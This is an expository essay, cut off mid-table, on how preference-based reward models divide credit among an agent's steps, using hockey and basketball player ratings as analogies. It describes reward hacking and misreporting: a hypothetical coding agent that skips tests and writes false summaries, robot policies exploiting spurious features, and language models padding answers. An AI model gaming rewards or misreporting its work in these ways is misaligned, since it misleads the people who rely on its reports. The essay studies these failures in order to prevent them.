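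The factor *P*(1 − *P*) measures how uncertain the verdict was. It is 0.25 for an even choice, about 0.01 when people choose one side 99% of the time, and 0 when they always do. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the last case. A safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an equal chance of winning some amount or losing 10. A judge who never makes mistakes always ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss. These rankings are the same whether the win is 9 or 11, even though the safe action is best when it is 9 and the risky action is best when it is 11.

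### When two steps nearly always occur together

Most steps do come apart occasionally, as the Sedins did. In a linear regression with two inputs, the variance of the first estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_1)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,s_1^2}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

Here *σ*² is the variance due to chance, *n* is the number of observations, *s*₁² is the variance of the first input, and *ρ* is the correlation between the inputs. The last fraction, called the variance inflation factor, is about 10 at a correlation of 0.95 and about 50 at 0.99. The formula holds approximately for verdicts, with each comparison weighted by *P*(1 − *P*).

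When two steps have a correlation of 0.99 across comparisons, 1,000 comparisons give about as much information on one step's reward as 20 comparisons in which the steps vary independently. An agent can easily reach such a correlation. Suppose exactly one episode in each pair includes the tests and exactly one includes the summary. If these are the same episode in 199 pairs out of 200, and the tests are equally likely to be in either episode, the correlation is 0.99.

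For the Sedins, the shares of ice time imply a correlation of about 0.87 between their columns, which gives an inflation factor of about 4 and doubles the standard error. Macdonald's figures fit this well. Patrick O'Sullivan played almost exactly as many minutes as Daniel but spent no more than 30% of them with any one teammate. His standard error was 0.18, and Daniel's was 0.33.

Inflation affects the individual rewards much more than their sum. The data can show quite precisely that the tests and the summary are together worth 1 without determining the value of each. This is harmless to someone who needs only the return of episodes like those in the record, but it matters as soon as a policy produces one step without the other.

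### A constant that equal-length comparisons cannot fix

Comparisons of equal-length segments cannot detect a constant added to every step reward. This is harmless if every episode has the same length, but it can change which behavior is best if the agent can affect when the episode ends. Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 per step and can either reach its goal in 4 steps or wander until the episode ends at 10 steps. Going straight to the goal is better, with a return of −4 instead of −10. If 2 is added to every step reward, the returns become 4 and 10, and wandering is better. Comparing 3-step clips would not reveal the change, because any two clips have equal returns under both reward functions.

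Knox and colleagues use a similar grid world, in which changing the reward per step from −1 to +1 makes the best policy avoid the goal. In their own experiments on grid worlds where episodes could end early, the standard method did very badly without a correction, with both simulated and human preferences. They suggest that this may be one reason researchers so often make all episodes the same length.

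Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to an average of zero, which selects one of the possible constants without evidence that it is the right one. In the robot example, all steps have the same reward, so rescaling would make every reward zero and remove the reason to hurry.

Comparisons between episodes of different lengths contain the missing information. If a person compares the 4-step success with the 10-step failure, adding 2 to the reward for each step changes the difference in returns by 12, which would reverse the expected verdict. For language models, whose responses vary in length, a constant reward per token would measure how much people like longer responses, all else being equal.

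Player ratings have the same gap because both teams normally field the same number of players, so Rosenbaum, Ilardi and Jacobs all set the average player's rating to zero. This choice is safe in sport because a coach can't respond to a high average rating by adding a player. Hockey could supply the missing comparison, since a penalty leaves one team a player short for a few minutes, but Macdonald's 2010 ratings exclude those minutes.

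### Why many steps with one verdict are not many observations

Analysts of American football often estimate a team's chance of winning from the score, the time left and the position of the ball. They usually label every play with the final result of its game and fit a model to all the plays. Value functions that assign credit to tokens are trained the same way when the target for every token is the final score of its response.

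The number of plays makes such a dataset look larger than it is. The football data in *Analytics, have some humility* (2023) contain 229,635 first-down plays (the first play in each set of attempts to advance the ball) but only 4,101 games with a winner. The effective number of observations is somewhere between the two.

Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2024), in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, compared a machine-learning model's estimates with the true chance of winning in a simplified game. The ball starts in the middle of a very short field and moves one line left or right on every play, with equal probability. Reaching either end scores a point, and the game ends after 56 plays. These rules let them calculate the true chance of winning from every position.

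With 4,101 simulated games, the model was about as accurate as one trained on 56% as many plays, each from a separate game. That percentage fell to 31% with half as many games and rose to 84% with twice as many. Brill and colleagues expect it to be lower for real football, which has far more possible situations. Training on all 56 plays from each game was still much better than training on one, so plays that share a result do add information.

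Labelling each play with the game's result helps because situations recur across games. A tied game at midfield with ten plays left occurs in many games, some of which the team wins and some of which it loses, so averaging those results gives an estimate of its value. If a situation occurs in only one game, it has only one result, and giving that game's 55 other plays the same label adds little information about it. Long episodes from a language model are more like the situation that occurs once, because almost every text is new, so the reward model has to rely on similarities between situations.

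The estimates were also much worse early in the game. Brill and colleagues say this is because large leads are rare at that stage and because late situations are easier to connect with the final result. Emadi's fading signal is also weakest for early steps.

Treating the plays as independent also makes the results look too certain. A common way to measure uncertainty is to draw plays at random, refit the model, and repeat this many times. Of the intervals made this way, 90% should have contained the true chance of winning, but only 60% did. Drawing whole games raised this to 71%, and drawing whole games and then plays within them raised it to 76%. To reach 90%, Brill and colleagues had to draw only 35% as much data each time, which made the intervals more than twice as wide as the originals. They could find that percentage only because they knew the true chances of winning.

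*The Calibration-Leverage Tradeoff in Exactly Solvable Win-Probability Models* (2026) estimates a larger effect for cricket. About 120 balls in an innings share one result, so sampling single balls understates the uncertainty by a factor of about the square root of 120, or 11. This factor assumes that all errors within an innings are perfectly correlated, and the football simulation suggests that the effect can be much smaller. In both sports, the first step in the remedy is to sample whole matches instead of single plays.

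The Bradley–Terry loss on summed rewards avoids part of this problem because it counts each comparison once, however many steps the episodes contain. The problem arises when a developer copies an episode's result onto each of its steps, or tests a reward model on thousands of steps from a few dozen episodes and reports the error as if the steps were independent.

### Trades, injuries and changes of line-up

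A dataset can separate two players' contributions if they sometimes play apart. In Macdonald's 2010 ratings, the ten skaters with the smallest standard errors had all played for at least two teams during the three seasons. Most had also played many minutes, which reduces the error too. But Lee Stempniak was among the ten with only 982 minutes per season, fewer than either Sedin, probably because he had played for three teams.

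Injuries can help in the same way, by forcing a player's usual partners to play without him. Neither trades nor injuries are random experiments, though. A traded player gets a new coach and a new role along with his new teammates. Rosenbaum notes that Jeff Foster replaced Brad Miller, a star of the Indiana Pacers, and that the team went on to have the best record in the league. This is evidence that Foster was good, but the team may also have changed in other ways between the two seasons.

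Using several seasons, as Ilardi and others recommend, reduces the noise and includes more changes of line-up. Only the changes of line-up can separate players who were otherwise always together, and only if each player's rating stays the same from one season to the next. Jacobs avoids that assumption by giving every player a new rating each season, but then a summer trade cannot separate players, because the regression treats the traded player as a different person at the new team.

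A reward model normally assumes that a step has the same value wherever it occurs, so data from another setting can help separate steps that occur together in the first. Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments for this reason. They find that most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar ambiguities, so combining them often helps less than one might hope. The programming agent, for example, could also work on projects that have no tests to run. If it still writes its usual summary, the data will include summaries without test runs.

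### Comparisons designed to separate steps

To help separate steps that occur together, researchers can cut episodes into shorter segments, start two episodes from the same point, or choose which episodes people compare, instead of waiting for a useful comparison to arise by chance.

Cutting an episode into segments separates two steps only if a cut falls between them. Suppose the steps are adjacent and segments of *L* steps start at random points, away from the ends of the episode. Of the segments that contain at least one of the two steps, 2/(*L* + 1) contain only one. This is 67% for segments of 2 steps, 18% for 10 steps and 4% for 50 steps. Shorter segments therefore separate adjacent steps much more often, but people find very short segments hard to judge. A segment that shows only the summary is also of little use if the person judging it can't tell whether the agent ran the tests.

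Comparing episodes that share a beginning is more precise, because the shared steps cancel and the verdict depends only on what follows. For the programming agent, a developer would restore the situation just before the tests. The agent runs them in one branch but not the other, and the developer appends the same summary to both. The difference *x* is now (1, 0), so the verdict measures the value of the tests alone.

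This takes about 80 comparisons if the tests are worth 1. Each verdict then contributes *P*(1 − *P*) = 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.2, to the information, so 80 verdicts reduce the standard error to about 0.25. That is enough to distinguish a value of 1 from the even split's 0.5. If only one ordinary comparison in 200 were of this kind, the developer would need about 16,000 ordinary comparisons to get 80.

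*R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains language-model agents on attempts that share a beginning, using scores from the task instead of human verdicts. After an attempt that doesn't fully succeed, the model looks for the turn where the problem first appeared and tries again from there, guided by its own diagnosis. The shared beginning cannot explain why one attempt did better, so the training updates only the turns after the split.

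When Shi and colleagues updated the shared beginning as well, the average reward of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 0.928 to 0.914 on simulated household tasks and from 0.721 to 0.706 on grade-school mathematics. These losses are small, and removing either of the other two parts of the method they tested had a larger effect. The retries also don't isolate the effect of a single turn, because the second attempt has guidance that the first lacked and can differ at every turn after the split. A better result shows only that the new ending was better as a whole. Isolating one step requires keeping the later steps the same, which is possible with a summary but often impossible when each action depends on the result of the previous one.

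An algorithm can also choose which episodes to compare. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with a hand-written reward function and learns corrections to it from comparisons. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current rewards and collects comparisons between its episodes and those of a reference policy, such as an older one. If the two policies behave too similarly, one version of the method selects, from all policies that could still be best, the pair that differs most in ways the earlier comparisons covered poorly.

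This procedure would reveal the error in the programming example. Once running the tests carries a penalty of 0.6, a policy trained on the even split skips them and writes the false summary. The next round compares that episode with one from a reference policy that runs the tests, a comparison that was missing from the record. A person who can see the log prefers the honest episode.

That is a good argument for collecting verdicts throughout training instead of only at the start, and it supports those who worry mainly about totals. If a wrong split changes what the policy does, the new behaviour can expose it. Otherwise, the split may not matter yet. But the correction comes only after the agent has learned to write false summaries and the judge has noticed them. A developer who releases the agent before adding the penalty would collect no such comparison.

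Even a well-chosen query can leave several ways to correct the rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that fixing a wrongly ranked pair is "generally underspecified", since one can raise the rewards in the better episode or lower those in the worse one. They favour lowering because they assume hand-written rewards are usually too generous. On a set of tasks known for misleading rewards, their method did at least as well as the alternatives and needed far fewer comparisons, though the judge was simulated. The assumption suits those tasks, but it may not hold for others.

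The simplest way to separate two particular steps is still to have someone judge them directly. A person who labels the summary on its own, knowing that no tests were run, supplies the missing information without having to match episodes. A developer who already suspects one pair of steps doesn't have to label the others.

### A test for a given dataset

Before training a policy, a developer can check whether a dataset can separate two steps. The simplest check is to count the comparisons in which an episode contains one step but not the other. If there are none, the verdicts provide no basis for dividing credit between the two steps.

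A count of pairs misses cases like the centre and the two guards. To catch these, the developer can run a regression that predicts one step's differences in count from those of all the other steps. The inflation factor is 1/(1 − *R*²), where *R*² is the share of the variation that the regression explains. An *R*² of 0.98 gives a factor of 50, even if no pair of steps is highly correlated.

Neural networks have no built-in list of step kinds, so a more general test is to fix how the reward is divided between the steps and see whether the fit gets worse. The developer sets the reward for the summary alone to 0, then 0.5, then 1, refits everything else each time, and compares the total loss over all verdicts. By the usual statistical standard, a difference of about 2 is enough to reject the worse value. With 1,000 comparisons, of which only 5 set an episode with both steps against one with the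 summary alone, the expected difference between the correct split and the even split is about 0.13, which is too small to distinguish them. With 80 such comparisons, the expected difference is about 2.1.

If several reward models trained from different random starts disagree about the summary, that is a clear warning that the comparisons don't determine its credit. Agreement is only weak evidence that they do, because models that all start near zero can all end near the even split.

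If the forced divisions fit equally well, the developer can collect branched comparisons and see which division predicts them. The judge must be able to see whether the agent ran the tests. A judge who reads only the summary will find the two branches identical and choose between them at random. The reward model will then correctly learn that this judge places no value on running the tests.

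## Does the credit follow the step or its circumstances?

If the Sedins had played more minutes apart, their ratings would have been more precise, and in the meantime readers could see from the large standard errors that the ratings were unreliable. Confounding doesn't show up in standard errors. It arises when a step tends to occur in circumstances that themselves affect the result, so the step gets credit or blame that belongs to the circumstances. For example, people die more often in hospitals than in hotels because hospital patients are sicker, and a larger sample of both would only measure this misleading difference more precisely.

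### A helpful step that looks harmful

Suppose half of an agent's episodes go wrong early because it misreads a configuration file. In 80% of these troubled episodes, the agent later takes a repair step, in which it rereads the file and undoes its changes. It also does this in 10% of the other episodes, as a precaution. Repair raises the chance of success in a troubled episode from 20% to 50%. Untroubled episodes succeed 90% of the time either way. In 1,000 episodes, this gives:

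| | With repair | Without repair |
|---|---|---|
| Early error | 200 of 400 succeed (50%) | 20 of 100 succeed (20%) |
| No early error | 45 of 50 succeed (90%) | 405 of 450 succeed (90%) |
| **All episodes** | **245 of 450 succeed (54%)** | **425 of 550 succeed (77%)** |

Repair never lowers the chance of success, yet episodes with a repair succeed 23 percentage points less often. Write *R* = 1 if the agent repaired, *Y* for the result, and *Y*₁ and *Y*₀ for the results the same episode would have had with and without a repair. The difference then splits into two parts:

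$$\underbrace{E[Y\mid R{=}1]-E[Y\mid R{=}0]}_{-23}=\underbrace{E[Y_1-Y_0\mid R{=}1]}_{+27}+\underbrace{E[Y_0\mid R{=}1]-E[Y_0\mid R{=}0]}_{-50}$$

The repaired episodes would have succeeded only 28% of the time without the repair, so the repair raised their success rate by 27 points. But the raw comparison is between these episodes and others that mostly had nothing wrong with them. Increasing the sample from 1,000 episodes to 100,000 reduces the standard error of the raw difference from about 3 points to 0.3, but the estimate stays at −23 points.

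The same problem affects verdicts on pairs of episodes. A person who prefers success to failure, and tosses a coin when both episodes succeed or both fail, will choose the episode with the repair only 39% of the time. If a reward model detects repairs but not the misreading or the final result, it fits these verdicts by giving a repair a reward of −0.46. This reward predicts new verdicts on the same agent's episodes as well as possible given the features the model detects, so a test on held-out comparisons won't reveal the mistake. Jia and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply, because it requires the true reward function to be among the candidates.

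Including the early error in the model corrects the sign of the repair's reward. Among troubled episodes, the person prefers the one with the repair 65% of the time, which corresponds to a reward of +0.62. Among untroubled episodes, the split is even and the reward is 0. A linear regression on success with one coefficient for the error and one for the repair gives the repair +19 points. This single coefficient is a weighted average of the repair's effects in troubled episodes (30 points) and untroubled ones (0).

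Return decomposition, which credits each step with the change in the predicted result, shows the same correction step by step:

| | Model that misses the error | Model that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted success at the start | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| After the early error | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| After a repair | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| **Credit for the repair** | **−0.13** | **+0.06** |
| After carrying on without a repair | 0.77 | 0.20 |
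| **Credit for carrying on** | **+0.10** | **−0.24** |

In the left-hand column, the repair is evidence that the episode is going badly, so the reward model penalizes the repair. In the right-hand column, the model has already assigned that penalty to the misreading.

Comparing only episodes from the same starting point, much as GRPO scores several responses to one prompt against each other, doesn't help here. The misreading happens after the start, so all 1,000 episodes in the table could have begun from the same prompt and the totals would still be 54% and 77%. The compared episodes have to be the same up to the moment just before the repair.

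Even so, a policy trained directly on whole-episode scores can learn from these episodes to make repairs. The average score is 0.67, so in troubled episodes a repair receives −0.17 on average and carrying on receives −0.47. Both numbers are negative, but the average update depends on the difference between choices made in the same situation. Repairing scores 0.30 higher than carrying on, so repairs become more likely. This works when the episodes are fresh and the policy can tell that something has gone wrong, as this one evidently can. A reward model may lack the information to tell, for instance if it can't read the agent's private reasoning.

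The mistake would also disappear if the reward model could detect whether the task had succeeded. Success alone would then explain the verdicts, and the repair itself would earn almost no reward. Confounding is therefore most dangerous where a reward model cannot check the result and has to rely on signs that usually accompany success.

### Coaches choose who plays and when

Basketball coaches choose their players deliberately. Rosenbaum found that, among players with the same game statistics, those who play 40 minutes a game rate about 2.2 points per 100 possessions higher than those who play 20. This is what we would expect if coaches notice things the statistics miss, such as good defending, and reward them with playing time. Coaches who know this much about their players will also use different players in different situations.

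Adjusted plus-minus holds teammates and opponents constant, but it can't correct for a circumstance that nobody has put into the equation.

In hockey, one important circumstance is where play starts. Play restarts with a faceoff, in which an official drops the puck between two opponents. A faceoff near the opponents' goal gives a team a good chance of shooting soon, while one near its own goal puts it in danger. Some coaches divide these starts very unevenly among their players. Habs Eyes on the Prize gives the example of Max Pacioretty, whose Montreal coaches gave him more starts in the attacking zone than nearly any other forward in the league, although he was also an effective defender.

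Manny Malhotra of the Vancouver Canucks had the opposite job. Driving Play's *Zone Start Adjusted Corsi* (2011) breaks down his Corsi, which is the shots his team attempted while he was on the ice minus the shots its opponents attempted. Per 60 minutes, it was +48.9 in shifts that began with a faceoff in the attacking zone and −31.2 in shifts that began with a faceoff in the defensive zone. He played 55 minutes of attacking-zone shifts and 179 minutes of defensive-zone shifts, and his overall figure was −9.3. If we swap those two ice times and keep all his rates the same, the overall figure becomes about +1.9.

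Driving Play's correction works out what an average player would have achieved with the same mix of starts and subtracts it. Macdonald puts the starting zone into the regression along with the players:

$$y=\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_jX_j+\sum_j\delta_jD_j+\zeta_{\mathrm{off}}Z_{\mathrm{off}}+\zeta_{\mathrm{def}}Z_{\mathrm{def}}$$

Each shift supplies two observations, one for each team's scoring. *y* is the attacking team's goals per 60 minutes, *X*ⱼ is 1 if player *j* is on that team, and *D*ⱼ is 1 if he is on the other team. The two *Z* variables mark shifts that start in the attacking team's offensive or defensive zone, and the *ζ* coefficients estimate the effect of such a start. The version for goals also has terms for the goalkeepers, since a good one makes the players in front of him look like better defenders.

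The equation gives a start in each zone the same value for every player, and it has no term for the score or for fatigue. The starting zone also can't stand in for other circumstances, such as the strength of the opponents. Malhotra had many defensive starts, but by the analyst David Johnson's index of opponent quality, he faced slightly weaker opponents than Henrik Sedin, who started mostly in the attacking zone. An article on CanucksArmy quotes the index as 0.980 for Malhotra and 0.994 for Sedin.

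### A correction that may go too far

The correction changed Daniel Sedin's standing a great deal. In a list of Canucks players published by The Hockey Writers, he ranked second by his team's share of shot attempts while he was on the ice, at 49.5%. After the adjustment for starting zones, he and his brother were among the three lowest of the team's forwards. The article's author considered this a flaw in the formula, which heavily penalised anyone who usually started near the opponents' goal.

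The author may be right, although a surprising result doesn't prove that the formula is wrong. Some of Sedin's shots surely came from favourable starts. But a faceoff in the attacking zone often follows a shot the goalkeeper smothered, so a player who creates shots also creates some of his own favourable starts. CanucksArmy's *Beware of What Zone Starts are Telling You, Part I* (2016) makes the general point that zone starts depend on more than the coach's decisions. Subtracting the full value of favourable starts takes away credit the player earned.

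The same danger exists for agents. If a careful plan at step 2 makes an error at step 5 less likely, a model that adjusts for the error leaves out part of the plan's benefit. An estimate of a step's total effect should adjust for what happened before the step but not for its consequences. The two are easier to separate in an agent's log, where the order of events is clear, than in a hockey season, where each shift is partly a consequence of the one before.

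Hockey Graphs' *a new way to measure deployment expected faceoff goal differential* (2015) reports that zone starts have a relatively small effect for most players. Malhotra and the Sedins are famous examples because their coach used them in such an extreme way.

### After the game is decided

Adjusted plus-minus in its simplest form counts a basket in a game that is already decided as much as one in a close game. But coaches often rest their best players once the result is settled, and the players who remain have less reason to try hard. Rosenbaum gave more weight to close situations late in a game and little or no weight to minutes after the result was settled. This keeps the least informative minutes from affecting the ratings much, but it requires a somewhat arbitrary rule for when a game is decided, and it discards some of the data when the data were already noisy.

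Deshpande and Jensen (2016), in *Estimating an NBA player’s impact on his team’s chances of winning*, tried to explain the change in the home team's chance of winning during each stint instead of the scoring margin. If the home team's lead falls from 5 points to 0 in the last minute of the first half, its chance of winning falls from 72% to 56%. The same 5-point drop, from 30 to 25, in the last minute of the game leaves its chance at 100%.

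They estimated these chances from games in seven earlier seasons with a similar lead at a similar time. Raw frequencies would have been absurd in rare situations. For example, a home team had trailed by 18 points after five minutes only once, and it won, so the raw estimate for that position was a 100% chance of winning. To avoid such estimates, they added imaginary wins and losses to every group of games. They then ran the usual regression on the 488 players of the 2013–14 season, with an extra term for each team.

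DeAndre Liggins's case shows how much context can matter. He played 84 seconds that season, made his only shot and took one rebound. His player efficiency rating, a popular statistic with a league average set at 15, was 129.47. His team already had a 96.7% chance of winning when he came on, and Deshpande and Jensen ranked him only tenth on the team. His rating was so high mostly because he played so little. The context is a separate reason to discount it, because even an hour of such play in decided games would have added almost nothing to his team's chances of winning.

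The method has a narrower purpose than adjusted plus-minus. Deshpande and Jensen describe it as a record of what a player contributed in the contexts he was given, and as unsuitable for forecasting. A good player whose coach uses him only in games that are already decided will rate near zero. The method estimates the chance of winning from score and time alone, so a player whose coach tends to bring him on when the opponents are tiring still gets credit for that advantage. The ratings are also very uncertain, with a 95% interval for LeBron James's rank running from 3rd to 317th.

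Whether to give less weight to play in games that are already decided depends on what the rating is for. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Ice Hockey for Context-Aware Player Evaluation* (Liu and Schulte, 2018) defines an action's value as the change in the chance that the player's team scores the next goal. Liu and Schulte chose this over the chance of winning because a coach expects professionals to keep playing well when they lead by two goals with a minute left. Their network uses location, time, score and the number of players on each side, but the data follow the puck and don't include every player's position. They had no true player values to check against, so they compared their ratings with goals, assists and future salaries.

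An agent's episode can continue after its outcome is decided. Once a task has succeeded, the agent may close its files and write a friendly closing message. If it rarely writes such a message after a failure, a reward model can give the message credit for the success. Crediting each step with the change in the predicted chance of success avoids this, provided the prediction already reflected the success before the message.

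### High accuracy and failing policies

Christiano and colleagues, among others, had reported odd behaviour from learned rewards, but Tien, He and colleagues (2022) were the first to study this kind of error systematically, in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used simulated tasks in which a robot arm reaches for a target, feeds a patient with a spoon or scratches an itch. They labelled the comparisons using a known reward function, so they could check the learned reward against the true one. They produced good and bad episodes by replacing varying shares of a well-trained policy's actions with random ones. They then fitted a reward model to 52,326 comparisons and trained a policy on the learned reward.

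| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards rated the poor policies above the good ones, so the training algorithm had done its job and the rewards were wrong.

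In the reaching task, the reward model's inputs included distractor features, such as joint speed, that had no effect on the true reward. High speeds happened to correlate slightly with high rewards in the recorded episodes. The policy folded the arm and spun it as fast as it could, far faster than in any recorded episode. Removing the distractors greatly improved performance, and the policy did worse when more of them remained.

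Removing misleading inputs didn't help in the feeding task, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which mattered to the task. Nearly all episodes approached the patient from the front, so moving the spoon further back almost always brought it closer to the mouth. The learned reward was higher when the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the head. This is as much a gap in coverage as confounding, since hardly any episodes showed what happens there.

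Another version of the feeding task is closer to the repair example. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the resulting policy's success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted view succeeded 99.0% of the time. The reward model therefore needed to observe the food to learn the reward from verdicts, even though a policy could do the task without that information.

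Tien and colleagues used small networks and synthetic preference labels, so their exact failure rates are a poor guide to today's reward models. Their warning about held-out accuracy remains more relevant. They also tried penalising the policy for straying from the recorded data, but this made performance worse.

Later work has tried to supply the missing information. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) pairs each verdict with the person's reason for it and uses the reason to indicate which differences between the episodes mattered. It reports significantly less causal confusion than earlier methods, but Nayak and colleagues found that, on their driving task, reasons added little beyond a simple penalty. Reasons should help most when they rule out a distractor that the verdicts cannot. For example, "the spoon reached the mouth" would rule out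 the speed of the joints.

### Long answers

For language models, the best-known possible confounder is length. Thorough answers are often long, so people who prefer thoroughness will often choose the longer response. A reward model that detects thoroughness poorly can still fit many of their choices by scoring longer responses higher, and a policy can then increase its reward by padding.

People may also like longer answers, and a correlation between length and reward can't distinguish between the two explanations. To hold the content fixed, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, took grade-school mathematics problems and compared a wrong answer to each with a correct answer of similar length and a wordier version of that correct answer. The answers averaged 184, 171 and 477 words, respectively. A reward model that scores answers on correctness should score the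 short and long correct answers above the wrong one equally often.

None of the five reward models tested judged correctness independently of length. An older one was no better than chance at choosing a short correct answer but chose a long correct answer at a high rate. It couldn't check the result, so it relied on length. Several newer and stronger models did the opposite and penalised wordy correct answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and the correction seems to have gone too far, as the zone adjustment may have done with Daniel Sedin.

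A language model wrote the longer versions and may have changed their style as well as their length, so the test can't fully isolate the effect of length. The newer models' mistake still matters in practice because it can lead them to rank a concise wrong answer above a correct one.

A correction can also move the problem elsewhere. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model on a strong reward model's score minus a penalty for each token. As the penalty rose from zero to its highest setting, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Confidence and accuracy also did not change when the model was trained without the penalty, so the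 penalty was responsible.

This is probably because hedging makes an answer longer. Reward models already penalize hedging. Fein and colleagues found that adding an expression of doubt to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. A length penalty further discourages the policy from expressing doubt.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can establish that a correction worked. They construct four starting policies for which every measurement on the test set, including the true reward, is identical. After training on the corrected reward, one policy improves cleanly, one improves but also picks up another bias, one gets no better and picks up another bias, and one gets worse because the correction went too far. Telling these outcomes apart requires measuring the trained policies' own responses. None of the 30 published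 works on such corrections that they examined reported all the necessary evidence.

One of its experiments shows how the choice of comparison can hide confounding. Across responses to many prompts, an existing method reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers afterwards, three of them with a stronger correlation than before. Some prompts need longer answers than others, so the pooled figure mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers. The circumstance here is the prompt, and comparing responses to the same prompt removes it. A shared starting point didn't remove the circumstance in the repair example, because the problem arose later.

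### Replays, randomness and balanced pairs

The most direct remedy is counterfactual replay, in which the agent tries a different action from the same moment. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, built a simulator for this in which eight agents fight a spreading fire. It can replay any moment with a different action but the same random events. Moghaddasi used replays to check four critics, networks that predict the team's return and derive each action's credit from the prediction.

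The critics predicted returns with an *R*² between 0.91 and 0.95, but the credit they gave to single actions was 9 to 42 times too large. They also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, as untrained critics did. A fire's course depends mostly on things other than one agent's next action, so a critic can predict the return accurately while badly misjudging that action's contribution. These critics learned from known returns rather than comparisons between episodes, but a reward model trained on comparisons can also predict totals well and divide them badly among steps.

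Replays take a lot of computation even in a simulator. In replays of a single step, the variance of the measured credit was 934 times as large when the fire spread independently in each replay as when the replays shared random events. When Moghaddasi followed each action to the end of the episode, even 256 replays per action were too noisy to rank the actions. Training with credit from replaying just one step still reduced the average burn score to 20.9%, compared with 26.6% for a shared team reward and 27.0% for credit from a learned critic.

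Randomising actions takes less work, because it doesn't require returning to an earlier moment. At some steps the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to repair, so the choice no longer depends on whether it is in trouble. In the example, episodes would succeed 70% of the time with a random repair and 55% without one, a difference of +15 points. This is the correct average effect, since repair adds 30 points in half of the episodes and nothing in the rest. However, some troubled episodes go without a repair they needed, which may be unacceptable outside a test environment.

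Language-model agents already choose partly at random, and a developer can often record the probabilities. Weighting each episode by the inverse of the probability of the choice the agent made gives the same answer from the original 1,000 episodes. The repaired episodes then count as

$$\frac{1}{1000}\left(\frac{200}{0.8}+\frac{45}{0.1}\right)=0.70$$

and the others as (20/0.2 + 405/0.9)/1000 = 0.55. Nobody has to know which episodes were in trouble, because the agent's own probabilities carry the relevant information. Sports analysts have no such record of a coach's intentions. The method breaks down if the agent always or never repairs in some situations. It is also awkward when a repair can take thousands of different wordings, since the developer then has to estimate the probability of repairing in any form, for instance by sampling the next step many times.

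Balanced pairs match the two responses on a suspected circumstance, such as length, to remove it from the comparison. This only works for circumstances someone has thought of, and trying to balance the data can produce the opposite bias, as it did in the newer reward models. If the matched circumstance is a consequence of the step, matching also hides part of the step's effect.

Causal reward models try to build the separation into the network. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the representation of a response into factors that should determine the reward and factors, such as length and style, that shouldn't. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects a trained model as it scores, using measures such as the number of characters, paragraphs and exclamation marks. Both methods depend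 on a judgement about what shouldn't affect the reward, which ordinary verdicts can't provide. That judgement is easy to make about exclamation marks but harder to make about a repair step, which matters a great deal in some situations and not at all in others.

### How to test a deployed reward model

A test for confounding needs two sets of comparisons. The first is ordinary pairs of episodes from the current agent. To build the second, a developer finds moments when the agent is about to take the suspect step and creates two branches from each. The agent takes the step in one branch and has to do something else in the other, and the same policy finishes both. People then compare the finished branches without knowing which is which, and the developer checks how often the reward model's choices match theirs.

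In the repair example, 89% of the moments before a repair are in troubled episodes, so people would choose the branch with the repair about 63% of the time. The confounded reward model predicts 39%, and about 30 branched pairs are usually enough to reveal a gap of that size. On ordinary pairs, people choose the episode with the repair 39% of the time, which matches the model's prediction. Agreement on ordinary pairs combined with disagreement on branched ones identifies confounding, because a model that was merely noisy or badly fitted would do poorly on both.

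Judges comparing branches need to see whatever determines success. Some steps, such as sending an order or treating a patient, can't be undone, so the developer can't go back and try the other option. In those cases, the agent can choose at random before it acts, as long as both options are acceptable. To test a feature of a text, such as its length, the developer can compare edited versions with the same content instead of branches.

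If the test reveals a problem and the developer corrects it, the trained policy needs another check. Lamparth and colleagues recommend running the corrected reward model with at least two different starting policies and measuring the responses' correctness, length, confidence and flattery. In their own experiment, a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the penalty worked.

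## Does regularisation correct the credit or move the error?

Unlike a length penalty, which targets one suspected bias, regularisation pulls every estimate towards a default value, usually zero, when the data are too noisy or too correlated to determine the estimates alone.

Sill (2010), in *Improved NBA Adjusted +/- Using Regularization and Out-of-Sample Testing*, showed how much regularisation could help. Sill tested player ratings on the NBA games of March and April 2009 after fitting them to earlier games. For each stint of a test game, he used the ratings of the ten players on the court to predict the margin. He then added up the predicted margins and compared the total with the game's actual margin. The figures below are root-mean-square errors in points per game.

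| Method | Seasons of data | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Average home margin, with no player ratings | – | 12.58 |
| Adjusted plus-minus (APM) | 1 | 12.76 |
| APM | 3 | 12.01 |
| APM with a ridge penalty | 1 | 11.54 |
| APM with a ridge penalty | 3 | 11.47 |

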